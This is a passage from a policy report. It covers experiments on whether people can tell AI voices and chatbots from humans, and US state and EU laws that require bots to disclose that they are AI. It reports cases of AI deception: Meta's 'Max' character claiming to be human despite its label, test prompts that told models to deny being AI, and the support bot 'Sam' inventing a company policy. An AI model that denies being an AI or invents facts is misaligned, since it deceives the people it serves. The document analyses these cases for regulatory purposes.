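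The clone experiments may also explain why trust in real speech has fallen. Listeners judged the same 40 human recordings to be human 81% of the time when the other voices were generic, and 62% of the time when they were clones. The researchers collected both sets of answers on the same day, so public attitudes had no time to change. The gap of 19 percentage points is more than twice the fall that Müller and Choong found over five years. People seem to doubt real voices more when they hear them alongside good fakes, which could account for much of the fall without any lasting change in how the public hears speech.

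### Overheard conversations

People recognise AI voices more often when the AI has to converse. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded volunteers talking to nine systems that take in speech and answer in speech, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an online game, 397 people then heard dialogues of 20 to 60 seconds and made 2,968 judgements about whether the second speaker was human. Some of the dialogues were between two humans, and in others speech software read out a script, often one adapted from a human conversation.

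To pass, a system had to be called human at least half the time, and none of the nine was. In Chinese, judges called the systems human 10% to 23% of the time and real people human 70% of the time. In English, they called the systems human 7% to 31% of the time and real people human 87% of the time. The English comparison is weak, however. Judges recognised 70.3% of human speakers across both languages, almost exactly the Chinese figure, so only about 2% of the judgements of human speakers can have been in English.

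The table puts the clips and the dialogues on one scale, with d′ calculated from the percentages.

| Experiment | What people heard | AI called AI | Humans called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Pizzi | Clips, 13 systems | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.2 |
| Müller and Choong | Clips, 138 systems | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.9 |
| *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* | Single sentences, generic voices | 59% | 19% | 1.1 |
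| *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* | Single sentences, clones | 42% | 38% | 0.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Dialogues, speech-to-speech systems | 83.6% | 29.7% | 1.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Dialogues, software reading a script | 63.8% | 29.7% | 0.9 |

The machines failed even though Li and colleagues had made the test easier for them. The researchers discarded dialogues in which a system said that it was an AI, evened out the pauses between speakers, and left out many human conversations with interruptions, which the systems could not imitate. But the systems date from 2024 and 2025, and their instructions were brief. In one prompt, the researchers asked the system to play a friend back from a holiday in Europe and to make its expression "more humanlike". In text conversations, a carefully chosen persona made a large difference, but nobody has tried an equivalent persona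 with these voice systems.

To find out what made the machines recognisable, Li and colleagues had 36 graduate students rate the dialogues on 18 features. The systems came close to humans in memory, logic and pronunciation. They did badly on rhythm, intonation and stress, rarely said "um" or took an audible breath, and conveyed little emotion. They also agreed, thanked and apologised too much, in sentences that sounded like written text. A system might respond to someone's plan to spend five days travelling around Korea with "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!" The ratings probably exaggerate the differences, because three experts who knew which speakers were machines reviewed the ratings and changed 29% of them.

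Most of these weaknesses concern delivery and manner, which developers can change, as Google did when it gave Duplex its hesitations in 2018. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, tested the effect of such changes. They scripted the openings of four scam calls, including every "uh" and "um", and had both AI voices and humans perform them. The 22 listeners relied heavily on pauses, filler words and emotion, and were right only 37.5% of the time. Bhatti and colleagues describe d′ as close to zero, but accuracy that low implies about −0.6, so the listeners were interpreting the cues backwards. The study used only two human speakers, so the result may reflect how those two people read a script aloud more than how human voices sound in general.

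In Li and colleagues' study, the judges who knew AI best were right 78.8% of the time, and those who knew it least 64.2%. The experienced users may have been better at recognising AI voices, or they may just have answered "machine" more often. About two-thirds of the dialogues contained a machine voice, so a judge who always gave that answer would have scored about 67%. If experienced users were better at it, a likely reason is that the systems still sounded like ordinary voice assistants, whose way of speaking regular users know. In the text experiments, where the models played a character, frequent chatbot use did not predict accuracy.

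### Live calls

Li and colleagues' judges could only listen, not ask questions or interrupt. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) came closer to an ordinary encounter by putting 200 people on video calls with AI agents that had a synthetic face and voice. The researchers did not tell participants that they would meet an AI, and the agents had instructions to present themselves as human and lead the conversation.

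Afterwards, 80.5% of participants said they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI, and another 13% said within 30 seconds. Only 1% said they never had. These figures probably overstate how well participants recognised the AI, because asking how long it took them to realise revealed that the other party was an AI. No one in the experiment talked to a human, so it also couldn't measure how often people mistake a human for an AI.

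Much of what gave these agents away would have been hidden on a telephone call. Participants mentioned unnatural movement most often, and four of the seven most common cues were visual. They rated the voice as more realistic overall than the face or the conversation. The agents took an average of 3.79 seconds to reply, while English speakers usually take about a quarter of a second. A listener on the telephone would surely notice such a delay, but faster software can remove this kind of fault.

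Some of these agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model than any in Li and colleagues' test. But no published experiment seems to have put people on a live audio call with either a human or a current AI and asked them which it was, so Grok Bot and the other agents that now phone businesses appear untested in this way. The clip experiments suggest that the sound of their voices could pass as human, but it is unknown whether their timing and manner could too.

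### Why honest callers are doubted

When a bank employee calls a customer about a suspicious payment, the customer has reason to wonder whether the voice is real. Dennett expected this harm from counterfeit people. A disclosure duty applies to machines, so it gives the employee no way to prove that the caller is human. Saying "I am human" doesn't help, because a fraudulent bot can say it too.

The disclosure duty can help human callers indirectly. If every AI caller announced itself, any caller who did not would be human. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 calls come from AI and that people judge voices as the players in Müller and Choong's 2026 game did. Without disclosure, they would suspect 71 of the AI callers and 323 of the 900 humans, so 18% of their suspicions would be correct. If 80 of the AI callers then announced themselves, only 20 of the remaining 920 callers would be AI. Listeners who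 stayed as suspicious as before would suspect 14 of those 20 and the same 323 humans, so just 4% of their suspicions would be correct.

(People answering the telephone are probably less suspicious than players who knew that half the clips were fake, so 323 is too high for everyday calls.)

Listeners could become more trusting of callers who do not say they are machines, and in this example they would be right 98% of the time. But the 20 machines that do not identify themselves would include the ones run by fraudsters, and trusting those does the most harm. A customer who cannot risk that mistake would still have to doubt a real bank employee, unless the employee could prove who was calling by some means other than a voice.

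Walsh's design rule, that machines should not sound like people, would help human callers more than an announcement would. Listeners believed real voices more readily when the AI voices around them were easier to recognise. However, honest companies would have to give up voices that customers find pleasant, and fraudsters would go on using clones.

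## What California and other US states require

In the United States, the duty to disclose a bot comes mostly from state law. California's general bot law covers any automated account, but only when someone uses it to deceive people about a sale or an election. Newer laws in New York, Washington and other states require a notice even without deception, but they apply mainly to companion chatbots, which are built to sustain a human-like relationship over many conversations. A customer service bot with a human name, such as Cursor's "Sam", can fall outside both kinds of law. Mondaq's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* lists California, Maine, New Jersey and Utah as the states whose chatbot laws cover more than companion chatbots.

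### California's 2018 bot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), usually called SB 1001, has been in force since July 2019. It applies to whoever uses a bot, so a shop is responsible for the chatbot on its website even if another company made it. To show a violation, a prosecutor would have to prove all of the following:

- The account is a bot, meaning an automated account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person".
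- It communicates with someone in California on a public-facing website or app.
- The user of the bot intends to mislead that person about its artificial identity.
- The purpose is to deceive the person knowingly about the content of the communication.
- The aim of that deception is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

Hiding that a bot is a bot is therefore not enough to break the law. Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot poses as a saleswoman called Emma but describes a sofa accurately. The shop has misled customers about who is talking to them, but not about the sofa. A prosecutor could argue that "I'm Emma from the sales team" is itself false content, but that reading would make the law's separate requirement of deception about content redundant.

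The definition of a bot leaves out accounts that people largely run themselves, such as a salesperson's account where an AI drafts some replies. The legislature also defined "person" to include companies, so a company could argue that the definition, read literally, excludes its chatbot because the posts are the result of a "person", the company itself. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would exempt most commercial bots.

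The ban applies to bots on websites of any size. The statute defines an "online platform" as a site with at least ten million monthly US visitors, but the legislature used that term only to exempt the platforms' service providers, such as web hosts, from any duty.

Under SB 1001, anyone who discloses that the account is a bot escapes liability, as long as the notice is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform people. The law bans one kind of deception, so someone who uses a labelled bot to lie about a product doesn't break it. They may break other laws, though, because the legislature left existing duties, such as those on false advertising, in place.

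A ticket reseller would violate SB 1001 if it ran an automated account named "Jess" on a fan forum and used it to pose as a fan and claim that only two seats were left, when the company knew there were hundreds. If the reseller clearly disclosed in Jess's profile and posts that the account was automated, SB 1001 would no longer apply, even though the claim about the seats would still be false.

California's law almost certainly does not cover Sam, the Cursor support chatbot that invented a company policy. The law applies only to knowing deception about a message's content, and nothing suggests that Cursor knew the policy was false. Sam's answer explained why users were being logged out and did not try to sell them anything. Sam also wrote by email, which may not count as one of the public-facing websites or apps the law covers.

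Sampson and Van Eecke write in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions* that the commercial part of the law is generally interpreted broadly enough to include any customer service bot. That is a fair reading of the words about purchases and sales, since helping customers helps a company sell, but it does not remove the need to prove intent. Companies still have good reason to follow it, because a label costs little and gives them a complete defence.

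Customers cannot sue under SB 1001. Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* suggests they might sue under California's unfair competition law instead.

### What AB 410 would have changed

In February 2025, Assemblymember Lori Wilson introduced AB 410, a bill to replace this narrow ban with a general duty to disclose. Under the amended text in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it identified itself in its first communication, answered truthfully when asked whether it was a bot, and did not try to mislead people about being one. The duty would have applied whatever the operator's purpose, including in health advice, dating and political argument outside elections. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation.

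A separate rule requiring truthful answers is necessary because a labelled bot can still deny being a bot. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) cites tests by the magazine *WIRED* of Meta's AI characters, which had "AI by Meta" printed below their profile pictures. When the testers asked "Max", a character modelled on the chef Roy Choi, whether it was an AI, it replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!" and kept up the pretence when pressed. The label might have been a sufficient defence under SB 1001, but the denial would have violated AB 410.

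Adding a label is much easier than preventing a bot from denying that it is a bot. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that a banner or a fixed first message would satisfy the duty to identify the bot. To prevent denials, it relied on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and on software from MIT that generates such tests automatically. Testing can find failures but can't show that it has found them all. If a bot wrongly claimed to be human in one conversation out of 10,000, a company with a million conversations would commit about 100 violations and risk up to $100,000 in penalties.

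By the time it reached the Senate, the bill defined "bot" more narrowly than SB 1001 does. It covered only accounts or applications that a reasonable person could believe were human and that used generative AI for substantially all of their posts. Simple scripts that post prewritten messages would not have counted, although SB 1001 covers them and people can use them for fake reviews. The amendments also exempted bots with some human oversight but did not specify how closely a person would have to supervise them.

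Telephone calls would have remained a difficult case under AB 410. California's older rule for automatic dialling devices requires a live human voice to first say who is calling, ask for consent to play the recording and mention any artificial voice in it. Legislators wrote that rule for recorded messages, and it is doubtful whether it covers an AI agent that holds a conversation. AB 410's wording was "online account or application", which might have included such an agent, but the bill did not mention telephones.

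LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) shows that the Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2 in June 2025 and that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in July. The Senate Appropriations Committee held it back on 29 August, and LegiScan lists no later action. There is no published reason for the decision. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations had warned in *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) of potentially significant costs to the state's courts from additional lawsuits. Microsoft supported the bill, so industry opposition is not an obvious explanation.

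### What triggers the duty

The states have tried four triggers for disclosure: intent to deceive, the likelihood that a reasonable person would be misled, a direct question, and any conversation with a bot. The experiments on text and voices offer a way to consider how each trigger would work when people can barely tell a bot from a human.

Under a law triggered by intent, such as SB 1001, the duty to disclose does not change as bots become more convincing. A bot that fools everyone is lawful if its operator did not mean to deceive. The best evidence of intent would be the bot's instructions. Several of the text experiments used prompts that told the model to deny being an AI, and a similar prompt in a company's files would be strong evidence of intent to mislead people about the bot's identity. But customers can't see the prompt, and one that contains only a human first name and a request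 to be friendly proves very little. The prosecutor would also have to show knowing deception about the content of the communication.

Laws that require disclosure when a bot could mislead a reasonable person cover more bots as the technology improves. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) require a notice when a business uses a chatbot "or any other computer technology" in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Sam would probably meet that test if it were talking to a consumer, because it has a human name. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, sets a similar test for companion chatbots.

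Low detection rates help to show that a bot can mislead people, but what people already know about the bot also matters. The people who missed most of Yan and colleagues' AI agents had only the conversation to go on. Someone who downloads an app advertised as an AI girlfriend knows it is AI, however human its messages seem. SB 243 may therefore never require its general notice for a companion openly advertised as AI. A fairly stiff chatbot on a shop's website, however, might mislead a reasonable customer, because shops also employ people to answer such chats.

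The public's level of suspicion also matters, and it can change even if people's ability to recognise a bot does not. If customers came to assume that every chat window was automated, fewer would mistake a bot for a human. A company could then argue that reasonable people were no longer misled and that it need not disclose anything. If that argument succeeded, customers who did not share the suspicion would lose a notice they needed.

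Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose this if the customer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know. "Am I talking to a real person?" should qualify, but a joke about sounding like a robot probably does not. Fines run up to $2,500 per violation. The law's definition of generative AI includes audio, so the rule can apply to telephone calls.

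This trigger gives the least protection to customers who take the bot for a human, because they have no reason to ask. Even Jones and Bergen's judges, who knew that a machine was present, asked directly in only 19% of games. At that rate, even if every bot complied, 810 of every 1,000 customers of undisclosed bots would not be told. Real customers, who have had no warning, would probably ask less often. However, a violation is easy to prove, because an investigator can ask the question and save the answer.

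Utah also protects businesses from enforcement of its disclosure rule if their AI, without being asked, identifies itself clearly at the outset and throughout the interaction. The law's text doesn't settle whether this covers a bot like Meta's Max, which has a permanent AI label but habitually denies being an AI. The company could argue that the label gives it immunity, and the state could argue that a label the bot contradicts isn't clear.

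In higher-stakes interactions, Utah requires disclosure even if nobody asks. Doctors, psychologists and members of other occupations that the state's Department of Commerce regulates must prominently tell clients, before or at the start of the interaction, when generative AI gives them significant personal advice or collects sensitive data such as health records. Under Utah Code's *Disclosure requirements* (2026), mental health chatbots must also identify themselves as AI in every case.

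New York has applied the same unconditional approach to AI companions. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction (no more than once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues. Proving a violation doesn't require showing what the operator intended or what a user believed, so a screenshot of a conversation without the notice would be strong evidence. Fines can reach $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

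An unconditional duty to disclose is therefore the best option when people can do no better than chance at telling AI from humans. The drawback is that many people receive a notice they don't need, and whether repeated reminders help is a separate question. An unconditional duty also shifts the legal argument to which systems count as companions. For example, SB 243 excludes bots used "only" for customer service, productivity and a few other purposes, so a general assistant that people use for both spreadsheets and loneliness is hard to classify.

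The table compares the main laws by the bots they cover, the trigger and the means of enforcement.

| Law | Bots covered | When a notice is due | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1001 | Automated online accounts | When the user of the bot intends to deceive people about a sale or vote | No private lawsuits under the law itself |
| Maine | Chatbots in consumer trade | When a reasonable consumer may be misled | State unfair trade practices law |
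| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots | When a reasonable person would be misled, or the operator knows the user is a minor | Lawsuits by injured people, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Utah | Generative AI in consumer transactions | When a customer clearly asks | State fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
| New York | AI companions | Always | Fines of up to $15,000 a day |
| Washington, from 2027 | AI companions | Always | Private lawsuits |

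The two laws that always require a notice apply only to AI companions. Of the laws that cover ordinary commerce, Maine's comes closest to protecting customers who don't suspect they are talking to a bot.

### The companion chatbot laws

Companion chatbots have attracted most of the recent legislation. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve state laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

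Most of these laws cover only bots with human-like features that sustain a relationship over several conversations. Five states (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) use a broader definition that includes any bot that simulates human conversation. This definition could cover customer service bots, but every state except Hawaii exempts bots that serve business purposes.

California's SB 243 requires a general notice that the user is communicating with an AI only if a reasonable person would be misled. Tobey and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they report that all twelve laws require a clear disclosure. Morgan Lewis also notes this difference between SB 243 and Washington's law in *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). If the operator knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 always requires disclosure, with a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot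 is not human and that it is time for a break.

Much of the legislation concerns harms that a notice cannot prevent. All twelve states require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten add special protections for minors, such as limits on sexual content and on techniques that keep children talking. Some forbid chatbots to present themselves as mental health professionals, and Colorado extends this ban to other professionals, including lawyers and dietitians. The legislatures evidently did not expect disclosure to be enough, since a teenager who knows that a companion is software can still become dependent on it.

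Washington has gone furthest in regulating bots that contradict their own labels. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) reports that Governor Bob Ferguson signed the state's law in March 2026. Companies will have to prevent companion chatbots from expressly representing themselves as human to any user, while several other states forbid this only with minors. If Max counts as a companion, its answer about being "the real deal" is the sort of statement the rule targets. Role play is a harder case. An adult might ask a companion to play a sea captain, and it might stay in character and say "yes" when the user asks whether it is really human. That answer would still be an express claim to be human, even if a notice at the start had told the user that the companion was an AI.

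According to Mayer Brown (2026), Oregon prohibits an AI companion from making statements to a minor that would lead a reasonable person to believe they are interacting with another human being. The rule therefore covers more than explicit claims to be human.

New York went further still on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026). From 1 January 2027, operators may not offer minors any of twelve "unsafe" features. These include output suggesting that the AI is a real or fictional character who is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions", as well as personal opinions, flattery and the use of personal information the minor revealed more than twelve hours earlier. Giving notice is not a defence, so the law is much closer to Walsh's design rule than to his announcement rule. Under the design rule, a machine should not seem human at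 all.

The new law also extends beyond companion chatbots to any generative AI that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which appears to include general assistants. Customer service bots are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics. Read literally, the ban would stop a history app from letting a 15-year-old interview a chatbot playing Abraham Lincoln. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, quotes the policy analyst Justine Gluck, who finds the prohibitions broadly worded and says it is unclear where ordinary conversation ends and forbidden behaviour begins. Because penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, cautious companies may make their chatbots much less engaging for minors.

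The law will also affect adults, because an operator may provide these features only after using an approved or reasonable method to confirm that the user is not a minor. The operator can't simply accept the user's word. At least one method it offers must either not require government identification or let the user remain anonymous to the operator.

California tightened its protections for children in September 2026. Chatbot developers in the state will have to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them, and submit to an independent audit, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

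The federal government has done much less. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission extended existing limits on robocalls to AI-generated voices, after voters in New Hampshire received calls imitating Joe Biden's voice. But Levy describes Congress as doing little to regulate AI, and President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate it themselves. His warning does not by itself cancel any state law, but Congress could override state laws with a federal statute. A company that now has to follow a dozen different definitions of a companion would have reason to welcome such a statute.

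### Free speech and anonymity

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and a disclosure law compels a statement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, raised this objection to AB 410. According to a summary of its letter by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the EFF argued that a duty covering every chatbot, rather than only malicious or deceptive ones, serves no significant interest and is unconstitutional. The EFF regards chatbots as a way for people to speak. People write the answers that a program gives to common questions, and they also write the code of more sophisticated bots.

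The committee accepted that the argument applies to scripted bots but doubted that it applies to generative AI, whose developers don't choose its sentences and often can't predict them. It cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that technology may weaken the connection between an AI's actions and anyone's right to free speech. She was writing about social media moderation, in a separate opinion that does not bind other courts.

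Many generative bots also reflect a good deal of human choice. An activist who spends weeks writing instructions for a chatbot, so that it argues for rent control in a particular voice, has a better claim that its speech is their own than a company that installs a standard assistant. The committee conceded that AB 410 might affect free speech rights when a bot follows a person's message this closely. A judge would have to decide each case based on how much a person had shaped what the bot says.

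The committee's other reply applies no matter who is speaking. AB 410 would have let bots discuss anything as long as they said they were bots. The committee quoted the federal appeals court that covers New York, which wrote in 2018 that courts review disclosure requirements less strictly than other limits on speech and "routinely" uphold them. It also quoted the appeals court that covers California, which wrote in 2024 that the First Amendment makes no constitutionally significant distinction between compelled speech and compelled silence. The second decision matters more for a California law, so AB 410's supporters could not have counted on an easy win in court.

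How easily a disclosure duty could be defended in court would depend largely on the reason for it. SB 1001 is easier to defend because it punishes knowing deception about a sale or a vote, but this also makes it very hard to enforce. A general duty needs another justification, and the committee's was that people have an interest in knowing whether they are talking to a human whenever they might reasonably be mistaken. The detection experiments strengthen that argument. In 2018 the EFF's side could have replied that people would usually notice a bot, but people now usually fail to notice one that is carefully disguised. However, the experiments measure only confusion, and a court might also ask what harm that confusion does in, for example, a friendly argument about films.

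Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that opposed AB 410, was more concerned about anonymity. It pointed out that whistleblowers and people with unpopular opinions rely on aliases online, and that some of them may come to use bots. One of its members had built a bot that tweeted whenever a Bay Area local council planned to discuss surveillance technology. The group wanted the law to stay focused on harmful and deceptive bots.

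A notice that says "this is a bot" does not reveal who runs it, so a whistleblower using a bot could stay anonymous as long as everyone complied. That anonymity is at risk when the authorities investigate an account without a notice. The law scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo warned in "Regulating Bot Speech" that enforcement could unmask anonymous speakers, because an owner who denies that an account is a bot may have to come forward to prove it.

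This danger is greater because people are poor at telling bots from humans. Where undisclosed bots are a small minority, most of those suspected of being bots are human, so an authority that acted on complaints would mostly investigate real people, including some with good reasons to hide their names.

AB 410 had this problem because it would have applied to anyone with an automated account. But Maine's and Utah's general rules apply to businesses dealing with consumers, so an investigator can ask a shop whether its chat window is automated.

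## What the European Union requires

Since 2 August 2026, providers of almost any AI system that converses with people in the European Union have had to make sure those people know it is an AI. The requirement applies whether or not anyone meant to deceive, unlike California's, and whether or not the customer asks, unlike Utah's.

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this is obvious (consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50*). A provider is the party that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Under Article 50(5), the information must be clear and distinguishable, reach people by their first interaction, and meet the EU's accessibility rules. Bots already on the market got no extra time to comply.

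The European Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026. According to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines apply only once the Commission has formally adopted them, which it could not do until all the translations were ready. The law could therefore take effect before the guidelines did. Even after adoption, the guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Several of the strictest requirements appear only in the guidelines, and a company could contest them in court.

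### Who owes the duty

If the company behind Cursor had built its support bot "Sam" and run it in the EU under its own name, it would be the provider and would have to tell customers they were talking to an AI. If it had rented a finished bot from a vendor, the vendor would be the provider and Cursor's company would be a deployer, a party that uses an AI system under its own authority. Article 50(1) places no duty on deployers. California's 2018 law, by contrast, holds a shop responsible for a chatbot that another company made.

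Placing the duty on vendors is efficient, since one vendor can build a notice into thousands of chat windows. But the deployer often writes the bot's instructions, and in the text experiments those instructions greatly affected how often people detected the AI. A shop could rent a properly labelled bot, name it Emma and tell it never to mention AI. The European Commission expects vendors to keep people informed throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it, so a careful vendor would build a notice that its customers cannot switch off. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* adds that deployers may need to cooperate so that the notice works on their sites.

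A shop that modifies the system, for instance by training it on new data, and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of the new system. It is less clear whether a shop becomes the provider if it changes only the name and instructions. If it does not, hiding the vendor's label does not breach Article 50(1), though it may breach EU consumer law, which bans misleading commercial practices.

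The duty applies to complete systems, so a developer that releases only a language model, with no chat interface, does not have to comply. Anyone who turns that model into a chatbot and puts it into service does, even if the chatbot is open source.

### The four conditions

The European Commission lists four conditions that must all hold. The system must be an AI system, its purpose must include interaction, the interaction must be direct, and the other party must be a natural person.

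Under the first condition, traditional out-of-office emails and simple rule-based replies need no notice. ELIZA would therefore probably be exempt, although judges took it for the human in 23% of Jones and Bergen's games. California's 2018 law, by contrast, covers any automated account.

Interaction means a two-way exchange. One message and one reply are enough, and the AI may write first. Spam filters and facial recognition gates do not qualify, because people cannot hold an exchange with them.

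An interaction is direct when the AI communicates with the person, usually in or near real time. A person who uses AI to draft support replies is an intermediary, so those conversations need no notice.

The last condition covers professionals as well as consumers, but not programs that exchange data only with other programs. Walsh's proposed law would also have required AI systems to identify themselves to each other.

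### Notices that count and notices that do not

Providers can choose the form of the notice. The European Commission suggests a banner or opening message such as "You are interacting with an AI system", preferably near the box where people type. A telephone bot can say "This is an AI-powered assistant" at the start of the call. A distinctive tone may accompany those words but cannot replace them.

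The Commission also lists notices that are insufficient on their own:

- A statement in the terms and conditions, a web address or the documentation, where few customers will look for it.
- A watermark or other mark that only machines can read. Article 50(2) requires such marks separately, for a different purpose.
- The bare word "assistant", which could just as well describe a person.
- "Services on this website use AI", which leaves customers to guess whether the chat is one of those services.
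- "This system uses LLMs", which describes the technology (large language models) and not what the customer is talking to.

National regulators have begun to explain the same rules to companies. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, accepts "I am an AI-powered assistant" but rejects "I am a digital assistant" as too general.

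A human name or portrait that may mislead people cannot serve as the required notice. But Article 50(1) does not ban human names, so a bot could presumably keep the name "Sam" if a clear notice appeared beside it.

Under Article 50(5), a notice is clear if people can easily see and understand it, and distinguishable if they can easily tell it apart from the surrounding information. Children and people with disabilities must also be able to understand the notice if they are likely to use the system. A shop that puts "AI" in pale grey letters among its opening hours would probably not meet either requirement.

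### When no notice is necessary because the AI is obvious

To rely on the exception for obvious interactions, a provider has to show that an average person would recognise the AI. The European Commission sets out two steps for defining that person. The provider first identifies everyone reasonably likely to use the system, including people outside its target market. It then considers how well-informed, observant and circumspect an average member of that audience would be in the circumstances. The expected level of awareness is lower if the audience includes children or elderly people and higher if it is made up of specialists.

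The exception applies only if that average person would have "almost no doubt left". The Commission sets no percentage, but the experiments suggest that this standard is hard to meet when people must judge from the conversation alone.

In Yan and colleagues' groups, participants judged 31.7% of the AI agents and 27.6% of the humans to be AI, so an AI was only about 1.15 times as likely as a human to be judged an AI. If a customer starts a chat thinking that a human and a bot are equally likely, the impression of talking to an AI should raise their estimate of the chance of a bot from 50% to about 53%. For that impression to make them 95% sure, they would need to be about 94% sure before the chat began.

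When people detect AI at close to chance, nearly all their certainty must come from the setting. The Commission's examples largely fit this pattern.

| System | Notice needed? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant open only to professional developers | No | They have no reason to expect a human |
| In-house assistant for trained employees | No | They know that the tool is an AI |
| Diagnostic aid for trained health professionals only | No | Its users have training |
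| AI in a home appliance that only helps to operate it | No | Its functions are limited to the appliance |
| AI character in a single-player game | No | No other person can take part |
| Helpdesk chatbot | Yes | Customers may think a human wrote the replies |
| Realistic avatar in virtual reality | Yes | Some users cannot easily tell it from a person |
| Robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal | Yes | Its realism leaves people in doubt |

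The exception can also apply outside the workplace, since the oven and the game are consumer products. But it rarely applies where a customer could reasonably expect a human, as in a shop's chat window or on a bank's telephone line.

Ordinary support bots are probably easier to recognise than Yan and colleagues' disguised agents. A provider could argue that its bot writes so much like a standard assistant that nobody would mistake it for an employee, but it would have to demonstrate this without any published measurements. Even a 90% recognition rate would leave one in ten customers mistaken, which is hard to describe as almost no doubt. For systems open to the general public, the Commission also rules out the exception if the AI would be less obvious to vulnerable users.

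Voices raise the same difficulty. The Commission treats a robotic voice as evidence that it is obvious people are talking to an AI, and a human-sounding voice as evidence that it is not obvious. In the October 2024 experiments, listeners judged 41% of generic AI voices to be human. A company could qualify for the exception by making its telephone bot sound plainly mechanical, as Walsh's design rule would require. Most companies will presumably prefer to keep a pleasant, human-sounding voice and add a sentence of disclosure at the start of the call.

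This exception differs from the American rules that apply when a reasonable person might be misled. In Maine, the authorities have to show that a bot may mislead people, while in the EU the provider has to show that people would have almost no doubt they were talking to a bot. The difference matters for bots that most people recognise but many do not, and for AI companions. Someone who downloads an openly advertised AI girlfriend may not be entitled to California's general notice, but the Commission says Article 50(1) covers AI companions.

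The argument that everybody now expects chat windows to be automated is weaker in the EU, because the Commission does not treat awareness of chatbots as proof that people recognise them. A company would have a better argument if it could prove its own customers knew its chat was always automated, because they would know this from the setting. The exception could therefore expand as automation spreads, even if people never get better at recognising AI.

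Other laws may require disclosure even when it is obvious that a person is dealing with an AI. For example, when a consumer buys a subscription to a chatbot or virtual coach, the use of AI may be an essential characteristic of the service. EU consumer law would then require the seller to disclose it before the contract binds the buyer.

### Reminders and direct questions

The European Commission thinks one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. It expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as conversations with children, emotional conversations and long relationships with AI companions. Riskier settings also include financial, legal and health advice, and complaint handling. A support bot like Sam could easily end up handling a complaint when an annoyed customer writes in.

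The Commission sets no interval for the reminders, whereas New York requires one at least every three hours. The Commission wants notices to suit the situation, partly because people stop noticing banners that appear too often. Slovenia's AKOS, by contrast, recommends showing the notice several times during use, particularly to vulnerable people. If a company follows that advice everywhere, its users might start ignoring the notices.

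Providers must also ensure that a system discloses that it is an AI whenever someone asks. Meta's "Max", which denied being an AI, would fail this requirement despite its label. So would an AI companion that stayed in character as a sea captain when its user sincerely asked whether it was human.

The system must disclose that it is an AI, even if nobody asks, when the conversation suggests that the person is probably confused or misled. A customer who writes "Thanks, I hope they let you go home soon" has not made the "clear and unambiguous request" that Utah's law requires, but has almost certainly mistaken the bot for an employee. Under the Commission's interpretation, the bot should correct the mistake.

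This is harder to build than a banner, because the software has to recognise confusion from what people write. It also has a weaker legal basis. Article 50 requires providers to inform people by the first interaction and does not mention later questions, so a provider could argue that its opening message satisfied the law. The counterargument is that if the bot then tells a customer it is human, the customer is no longer informed. No court has yet decided between these readings.

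### An agent writes to a stranger

AI agents make bookings, negotiate and write emails on someone's behalf, and often deal with people who never chose to use AI. The European Commission wants providers to build agents that disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. Article 50(1) mentions only the first disclosure. The Commission bases the second on the need to know who delegated the task and who is accountable for the result.

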